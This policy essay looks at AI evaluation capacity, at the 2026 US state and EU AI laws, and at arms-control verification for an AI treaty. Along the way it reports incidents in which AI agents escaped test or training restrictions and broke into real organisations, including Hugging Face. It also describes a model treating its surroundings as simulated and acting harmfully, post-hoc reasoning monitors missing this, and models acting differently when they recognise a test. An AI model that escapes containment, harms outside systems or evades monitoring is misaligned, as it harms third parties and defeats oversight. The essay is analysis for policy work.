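Secrecy would have done harm in this case. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had described its own incident, and two organisations learned of break-ins that they had missed. Anthropic also used details from OpenAI to build simulated tests for its models. It published the full Mythos 5 transcript for other researchers to study, but in July it held back the remaining transcripts to protect the affected organisations. AISI told GitHub, the platform its agents had used, about the malicious activity before publishing anything. Testers can keep most of the benefit of openness if they warn the people at risk before reporting what happened.

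### The price of safer testing

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. External tests of its unreleased models resumed on 31 August after being on hold for "several weeks", Reuters reported. Anthropic also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It refers to "significant cost and delays" but gives no figure.

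Investigations also take time and money. METR's inquiry at OpenAI took three people six days on site and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. It did not cover the causes in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to trace such causes too and accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default and to have the model try to escape before the real test begins. It also asks them to confirm that each task has a solution, state what is off limits, and watch every run as it happens. Large developers can take on this work. In the spring, before these incidents came to light, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, though it overlooked evaluations. A small testing organisation may have to run fewer tests or stop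 cybersecurity testing altogether.

Monitors need testing too. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But a different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

Some ways of saving money on testing shift the risk to people outside the test. When EquiStamp's chief executive raised the problem of buying unpublished software flaws for a harder test, one leading developer replied that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

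Safer test conditions also make some results less informative. Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. A model that obeys an explicit order to stay within the exercise may behave differently without that order.

Simulation avoids harming outsiders but has a similar weakness. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about predicting what they would do on the real internet.

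## Whether regulation needs testing capacity first

A law can order developers to stop once a model can help someone build a weapon, but an inspector who can't measure that ability won't know who has broken the law. Many supporters of evaluation conclude that governments should learn to test AI systems before they regulate them. If they are right, testing capacity may be worth paying for even in years when no result changes a decision, because it makes later rules possible.

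### The case for measuring first

Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark made this argument in their 2021 paper *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Their best example was facial recognition. In 2018, a research project called Gender Shades showed that commercial systems worked less well for some genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response, without any new law. The project built on a dataset and method from NIST, the US government's measurement agency, which later tested more than a hundred systems.

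Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do the core of this work themselves. Companies update their systems constantly, so a check at release soon goes out of date. If officials don't help set the standards, companies may end up judging their own systems.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would fund measurement schemes that suited their commercial interests. That looks fairly accurate, since by 2026 the leading developers had written their own danger thresholds and chosen most of their evaluators. Whittlestone and Clark were less far-sighted about access. They expected governments to test what any customer could buy, and did not ask for privileged access to companies' internal information. Tests limited to products on sale would have missed the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to sell it.

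*The Closing Window* (2026) makes the strongest recent case that testing capacity must come first. It argues that before anyone builds a system that could directly cause a catastrophe or automate AI research, governments need to know when to restrain AI development. Without a view into the companies, officials might not know that such a model existed until after its release. But the paper also calls, at a minimum, for a law that requires developers to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers. On this account, governments need some regulation to measure AI systems, and only the rules that restrain development have to wait for the measurements.

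### What the laws of 2026 require

Lawmakers have mostly avoided the measurement problem by choosing thresholds that are easy to check. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would need about four months to do that many. The law's main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Officials can check both numbers without testing a model, but neither measures whether the model is dangerous.

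SB 53 followed SB 1047, a broader and stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom also convened a group of experts, and SB 53 seeks to carry out the recommendations in their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 calls its approach "very light-touch".

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) follow the same pattern. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three states have in effect set a national standard, since no large developer will want to avoid all of them. The EU's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

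| Rule | Who tests or checks | Highest penalty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, including adversarial tests; the European Commission may run its own evaluation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to enforce since August |
| California SB 53 | The developer, against thresholds it sets itself | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
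| New York RAISE Act | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | Audits start in January 2028 |
| White House accord | The signatories and outside auditors | None | Signed in September |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The developer must follow its framework and publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses only internally, every three months by default. These internal-use summaries cover part of what Whittlestone and Clark left out.

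Under SB 53, the developer still chooses the thresholds and the tests. It can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did with its own policy in February 2026, without breaking the law. SB 53 improves on a voluntary promise by making such changes visible and making it illegal to ignore the framework while it is in force, but the state can't object that the thresholds are too high.

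The EU's rules give developers less discretion. Providers of the riskiest models have to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, and it can order a provider to restrict or withdraw one. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. These powers also depend most on testing capacity, because a company ordered to withdraw a profitable model will challenge the measurements behind the order.

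The White House accord promises outside auditors too, but the government can't fine a signatory for breaking it.

### What an auditor would check

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to verification. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

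The bill's audit requirement goes further than anything the developers had agreed to by themselves, and the Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may have accepted the requirement partly because the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, not whether the model is safe. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework and recorded the results properly without asking whether the tests could detect the danger. A developer could therefore pass the audit even if its framework relied on an honesty test that models recognise as a test.

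The penalties may also be too small. A developer that fails to commission an audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million for the first violation. If a thorough audit cost $2 million (a made-up figure), a company that cared only about money would skip its first audit. Illinois' attorney general, Kwame Raoul, acknowledged at the signing ceremony that some might think even $3 million was not enough and called it "a beginning step", according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*.

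Audits also require competent auditors, and California has begun to work on the supply. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), and CIO Dive reports that he signed AB 1405 the same day. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. SB 813 requires a state agency to certify organisations that can verify AI models by 1 January 2028. Illinois will start requiring audits, which involve similar work, on that same date, so the first auditors will have had little time to build a record.

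The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* points out that even a respected evaluator can depend on the kind of model it is investigating. For its Hugging Face inquiry, METR used a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. More public money might not have ended that dependence, because METR might still have needed an AI model to read all the agents' messages.

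A shortage of evaluators can weaken a rule that requires testing. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, generally asks for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models. But it exempts a developer that has searched early and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The fewer qualified evaluators there are, the more often developers can use this exemption. This is the best practical argument for paying for testing capacity now, and it also weakens Alfour's complaint that evaluators are preparing for laws that don't exist.

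### How American drug law built its own tests

The opposite view is that rules create capacity, because nobody trains inspectors or develops tests to enforce a rule that doesn't exist. American drug regulation is a good source of evidence because Congress greatly strengthened the law in 1938 and again in 1962.

Before 1938, a company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. In 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Scientists already knew how to test a substance on animals, and such a test would have revealed the danger. The company hadn't done one because the law didn't require it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol.

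The 1938 law required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This gave the FDA a stream of data and a reason to employ people who could judge it. One of them, Frances Kelsey, delayed approval of the sedative thalidomide, starting in 1960, by repeatedly asking for better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale.

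Companies still didn't have to prove that their drugs worked. The FDA had sometimes considered effectiveness anyway, when a drug was so dangerous that only a real benefit could justify it. After the thalidomide disaster, the 1962 law required evidence of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Researchers already had the basic method, since British doctors had published a randomised trial of the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948.

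The FDA was not ready to apply the new standard on the scale that the law required. The standard also covered drugs that had come onto the market since 1938, and in 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences for expert panels to review them. The FDA did not define a well-controlled study in regulations until 1970. By 1984, it had judged about 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these products for decades, but the agency had no systematic knowledge of which ones worked until the law required it to review them.

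In both cases, a workable method came first, then the law, and then most of the capacity. The strict version of the capacity-first argument therefore fails here. If Congress had waited until the FDA could review every drug, it would probably have waited a very long time, because the law itself made companies pay for trials by barring them from selling a new drug without evidence. The American state laws on AI create no such pressure, because a developer may release a model after weak tests as long as it describes them honestly.

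The comparison with drug regulation is more encouraging for capability testing than for propensity testing. Testers can already show that a model is able to break into a computer, so capability testing is at least as advanced as animal testing was in 1937. Propensity testing has no equivalent of the streptomycin trial, because a model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and act differently. A law that required proof of a model's good intentions might produce a lot of paperwork before anyone had a useful way to test for them.

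The pace is also very different. The FDA took 22 years to work through most of its backlog. Illinois' legislature sent SB 315 to the governor in June 2026, and the audits begin 18 months later. If AI systems' time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow more than twentyfold in those 18 months.

### Whether to wait for evidence

Researchers also disagree about whether regulation or measurement should come first. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. They worried about costly rules against dangers that nobody had shown to exist. Their 2025 follow-up in *Science*, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argues that policy should also speed up the production of evidence.

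In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from ever getting that evidence. Companies decide what to disclose, and harms that are hard to measure attract less research. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

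Casper and colleagues usefully separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, like a requirement to put nutrition labels on food. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to hurry with a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing information.

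They list 15 process rules, including registration of models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, and prompt incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments. They also defend thresholds based on computing power as a crude proxy for danger that may be the only practical one until agencies can evaluate models well.

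Their strongest point is that without such rules, an engineer who notices a fault has a reason to keep quiet about it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If this argument is right, waiting won't fill the gap in the evidence, and neither will a well-funded public laboratory that can test only what companies choose to show it.

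Casper and colleagues are less convincing about the downsides of their rules. They call the downside of wrongly making a company register a model practically negligible, which seems fair. But several of their other rules require risk assessments, and testing can itself do harm. The cybersecurity tests of 2026 led to break-ins to the systems of real organisations. A law that makes more developers run such tests should also specify how to contain them.

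Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors, including a vice president at Meta, had business interests that the statement did not disclose. Those interests are worth knowing about, but they don't make the argument wrong. Casper and colleagues also complain that the statement's proposals were too vague to act on. That objection is weaker now, because Bommasani was a lead author of the report behind SB 53, which turned several process rules on Casper and colleagues' list into law. The two sides now disagree mainly about how much evidence should be needed to stop a developer from building or releasing something.

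### Making developers state their assumptions

*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes a rule that would apply even where nobody can measure the danger. A developer who cites evaluations as evidence of safety would have to publish the assumptions behind them and justify each one to outside experts. If the experts found the justification inadequate, development of a high-risk system would have to stop.

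They list three assumptions behind tests of existing models: that the testers have thought of every way the model could do harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They list seven more behind predictions about future models. Developers must assume, for instance, that they are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better data and algorithms, and that their forecasts are accurate. No one has much of a track record with such forecasts, and there may not be many generations of models left to build one.

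Listed this way, the assumptions look more fragile than a single passed test suggests. If the seven assumptions for future models were independent and each was 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all seven held would be only 70 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the whole set, a developer would need to be more than 99 percent sure of each. Real assumptions overlap, so the true figure could be higher, but a developer who claims that it is should at least have to explain why.

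Under this proposal, a lack of testing capacity counts against the developer, whereas most current laws impose no requirements in response to a danger that nobody can measure. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse, but see no way to currently justify some of those for AI systems acting on their own. If applied strictly, their rule would therefore halt work on the most capable systems. Someone who thinks alignment is probably easy will see that as effectively a ban, while someone who takes the hard scenario seriously will say that developers should bear the burden of proof.

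METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic shows how the rule might work and where it could go wrong. METR criticized the company's argument but agreed with its conclusion. A regulator following Barnett and Thiergart might have treated that criticism as grounds for a halt, and stopping a harmless model would have been costly. But Anthropic could probably have avoided the halt by making a better argument, and a developer facing that penalty would have had a strong reason to make one from the start.

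The rule still needs some capacity, since somebody has to judge the justifications. Judging them takes fewer people and much less computing power than repeating all the tests. A government could therefore first require the list of assumptions and have experts review it publicly, then add the power to halt development once the reviewers had shown that they judged consistently.

### Enforcement by December 2026

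No regulator seems to have announced a fine against an AI developer under SB 53 or under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. This is little evidence of whether developers comply, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, and the New York and Illinois duties have not begun. California's first yearly summary of serious incidents is due from January 2027 and will be anonymised. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so a developer could have filed several without the public knowing.

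The attack on Hugging Face in July was the first obvious test of SB 53, and it is not clear that OpenAI had to report it. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was also far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The only other clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it requires signs of a materially higher catastrophic risk and excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI could argue that its agents were taking a hacking test. The state could answer that the test was not designed to elicit deception, and that agents had begun breaking out of their restrictions during ordinary training in May.

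To win that argument, California's attorney general would have to show that the agents' behaviour raised the risk of a catastrophe, but SB 53 doesn't give the state its own testers to measure that risk.

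## What an international agreement would have to measure

Governments that sign a treaty cannot demand documents from one another the way a state's attorney general can from a company, so each will want to know beforehand how it could catch the others cheating. This concern can shape an agreement, as it did in the negotiations over nuclear testing, where the two sides argued for years about what a seismograph could detect.

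### What the nuclear test bans covered

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether a country could test a nuclear weapon in secret. An explosion in the air leaves radioactive debris that drifts across borders. A small underground explosion is much harder to identify, because on a seismograph it looks like an earthquake. The experts proposed about 170 monitoring stations on land and ten ships. With these, they expected to be able to identify about 90 percent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. That would still leave 20 to 100 doubtful events a year, and inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

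American tests that autumn gave weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed, so US scientists raised their estimate of the smallest explosion the network could identify from 5 kilotons to about 20. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity could weaken its signal about 300-fold. In February 1960, the United States proposed banning only those underground tests that registered above magnitude 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons, which was about the network's limit. The Soviet Union accepted the idea with conditions, but the talks stalled after it shot down an American spy plane in May.

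The United States had meanwhile begun to pay for better measurement. Its seismic research programme, Vela Uniform, included seven underground nuclear explosions between 1963 and 1971. Researchers set off one of them, the 12-kiloton Shoal, in a part of Nevada with natural earthquakes, to compare the signals from explosions and earthquakes in the same area. In 1966, they set off a much smaller bomb in a cavity left by an earlier explosion. The signal was about 70 times weaker than normal, so Latter's trick worked, though less well than he had calculated.

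Early results also suggested that the Soviet Union had fewer confusing earthquakes than the Americans had feared. This helped the United States cut its demand from 20 inspections a year to seven by early 1963, while the Soviet Union offered at most three. If inspectors chose at random among 50 doubtful events a year, a country that tested secretly once a year for ten years would have a 78 percent chance of having at least one of its tests inspected under the American figure, and a 46 percent chance under the Soviet one.

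The two sides never closed that gap. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own equipment, but it did not ban underground tests. Both countries kept testing underground, and most of the roughly 1,000 American tests took place after the treaty.

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Explosions that large are easy to detect, but their size was hard to measure. In the 1980s, American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, largely because they had calibrated their estimates in Nevada, where the rock weakens seismic waves more than the rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does. Seismic magnitude rises by about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so an uncorrected difference of 0.35 between the sites would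 make a lawful 150-kiloton test look like one of about 440 kilotons. In 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The treaty came into force in 1990.

Historians generally treat detection as one of several causes behind the 1963 treaty. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, the Soviet Union regarded inspections as a cover for spying, and President Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate. The limits of detection explain a good deal about what the treaty left out, but much less about why governments signed it. Later events also suggest that measurement alone isn't enough. Today's monitoring network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton. Yet the comprehensive ban opened for signature in 1996 is still not in force, and the United States and China are among the countries that have signed but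 not ratified it.

### Three things an AI agreement could limit

An agreement on AI could limit computing power, the measured capability of AI systems, or the conduct of the people who build and use them. Each kind of limit requires different measurements.

| Limit | What someone must measure | Who could measure it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | How many chips exist, where they are, and what they are running | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Data centres, chip makers' sales records, monitoring devices |
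| Capability | What the strongest version of a model can do when pushed | Skilled testers whom both sides trust | The model without its filters, ideally with permission to train it further |
| Conduct | Whether people followed a rule, such as testing before release | Inspectors, auditors and whistleblowers | Logs, internal documents and staff |

Computing power is the easiest of the three to check from outside. A cluster of 100,000 leading chips draws well over 100 megawatts, which is hard to hide. But a data centre with a few thousand of them looks much like any other, and chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a new model. A treaty that counted only the chips on a country's own soil would also miss computing power rented abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes American restrictions of 16 November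 2026 that cover overseas data centres where Chinese organisations can rent computing power.

A model's capability can't be observed directly, and a treaty limit on it would give developers a new reason to hide it. A company that wants to advertise a high score will help testers get the best out of its model, but if a high score made the model illegal, the company would prefer that they fail.

A model's score can also depend on the software used to test it. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 varied so much with the testers' software that a treaty banning models that scored above 80 percent would have allowed it with one set-up and banned it with another. American seismologists had a similar problem when they estimated the size of Soviet nuclear tests in Kazakhstan using a scale based on tests in Nevada.

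Conduct can be easy or nearly impossible to check. Inspectors could confirm from records and interviews that a company tested a model before release. They would have far more trouble checking the understanding that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on 20 November 2026. He said that President Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Monitoring would require access to the procedures that armed forces guard most closely. Even with that access, inspectors might have to count an officer who approved every machine recommendation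 within two seconds as "involved".

The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Amodei now wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little human help. If a treaty set that limit at twice the previous year's pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic couldn't show whether the company had broken it, because the estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

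Gao Wen, who directs a Chinese state laboratory and opposes a general slowdown, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This restriction would depend on propensity evaluations, which are the least reliable kind when a system conceals its tendencies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned at the same event that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

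### Tests that rivals both trust

If the United States tested a Chinese model with secret questions and announced that the model was over the limit, China couldn't tell whether the result was sound or an excuse to hold back a competitor. If the United States shared the questions, Chinese developers could check the result, but they could also train the next model to answer them incorrectly.

Sharing the tests would reveal sensitive information. A good set of tasks about biological weapons shows which steps the testers consider hardest. Methods for drawing out a model's full ability would help a rival get more from its own models. The results would also show who is ahead, and in some theoretical models of technology races, knowing this leads competitors to cut back on safety.

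Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials favour safety talks partly because the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read this argument, which gives them a reason to share less.

As the 1988 experiment suggests, both countries could start by running their own tests on the same openly available model and comparing results before any limit depended on them. They would learn whether their scales agree, with little risk because anyone can already download the model. They could then share the general method and a set of harmless tasks while each kept its most dangerous tasks secret.

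To test secret models, engineers would have to build a sealed computer that runs one country's tests on the other's model and reveals only whether the model passed. Both countries would have to trust the computer, and nobody seems to have demonstrated one that rivals accept.

Friendly governments have already begun to test AI systems together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. In 2025, members compared tests in many languages and tests of AI agents.

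These exercises are useful practice in making measurements agree, and they are a reason to fund evaluation capacity in several countries. But the founding members didn't include China, and testing a model that anyone can download avoids the problems of getting access to a rival's unreleased system.

### What the verification proposals count as ready

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines ways to verify compliance with three example policies. It concludes that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. This makes an early agreement look more practical, but the difficulty then becomes getting states to accept inspections. The test-ban talks stalled on this point because the Soviet Union refused to allow more than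 a few.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for large-scale AI development and use, intended to reduce dependence on any one tool. The first uses security features inside the chips, which could log traces of the chips' activity for confidential analysis. Two more use external devices to monitor the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which all rely on people. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully implemented. Governments could start the layers that rely on people with fairly familiar methods, but some of the hardware still has to be built and tested against determined attempts to cheat.

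If each of the six layers had an even chance of missing a violation and they failed independently, all six would miss it only 1.6 percent of the time. But a secret data centre could defeat the three hardware layers together, because nobody would be reading the logs of chips they didn't know about. The other three layers would then all miss the violation 12.5 percent of the time. If a treaty required tests before release, the layers could help confirm that the tests were run on the right model but, like the Illinois audits, not whether the tests were any good.

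*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, found that countries could probably verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, though some would need several years of further work. Like the work of Baker and colleagues, the report bases much of its optimism on the specialised hardware that large AI projects need.

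The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Scher and Thiergart wrote their report, went furthest and published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of 2022, in a monitored facility. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the training limit, so nobody could quickly exceed it with a single unmonitored cluster. MIRI considers its plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but says the political will is missing.

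### Would a halt need evaluations at all?

MIRI's draft suggests an objection to funding evaluations. Someone who thinks the hard scenario is likely wants development to stop, and inspectors can enforce a stop by counting chips and operations, without testing what any model can do. On this view, money for test suites would be better spent on tracking chips. Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft, also criticises relying on tests of behaviour, which is consistent with the draft's approach.

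The objection is right about the first years of a halt, because governments could set a crude limit on computing power tomorrow and enforce much of it without new tests. But computing power is a stand-in for danger, and the relationship between the two changes. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability threefold each year, then in three years a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring such progress. Inspectors would have to enforce that ban through interviews and whistleblowers, and they would want capability tests to find out whether it was failing.

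MIRI wants a halt to last until development can proceed without the risks, and deciding when that point has come would take better propensity evaluations than anyone has now. Governments would also need a reason to agree to a halt, and in 2026 the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic probably did more to give them one than any planned test did. Chip tracking seems the more urgent investment for someone who wants a halt soon, while evaluation becomes more valuable the longer the halt lasts.

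### The US–China dialogue up to December 2026

The US and China agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start talks on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent wanted a "protocol" at the time to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place in September as part of trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it.

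After a summit in Washington later that month, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American version calls AI "Super Intelligence" throughout, Trump's preferred name for it, while the Chinese version refers to AI. Officials who have to decide whether an event is an "SI incident" will need a common definition.

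In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably employ technical staff. He thought an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be likely to trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital. The July break-in at Hugging Face would have fit Triolo's example, but it may not have caused the kind of harm Chan described.

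That incident also shows why a channel depends on measurement inside the companies. Four days passed before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Chinese officials might have suspected a deliberate attack during that time, and American officials would have had nothing to report.

Testing was on the agenda for the next round of US-China talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri went further in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging methods is easy and needs no verification, but a shared duty to test would have to be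 verified. Both governments would also have to impose that duty on their own companies, and Trump has resisted new restrictions in the US.

No public account seems to confirm that the next round of the dialogue took place. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* then reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. But in early December, The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of the dialogue and the incident channel as unclear, and said that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

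Computing power has stayed mostly outside these talks, although it is the easiest of the three limits to verify. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that handling chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. The new American restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen summit, and China objected to them. While one country uses chips to hold the other back, the other has little reason to disclose how many chips it owns.
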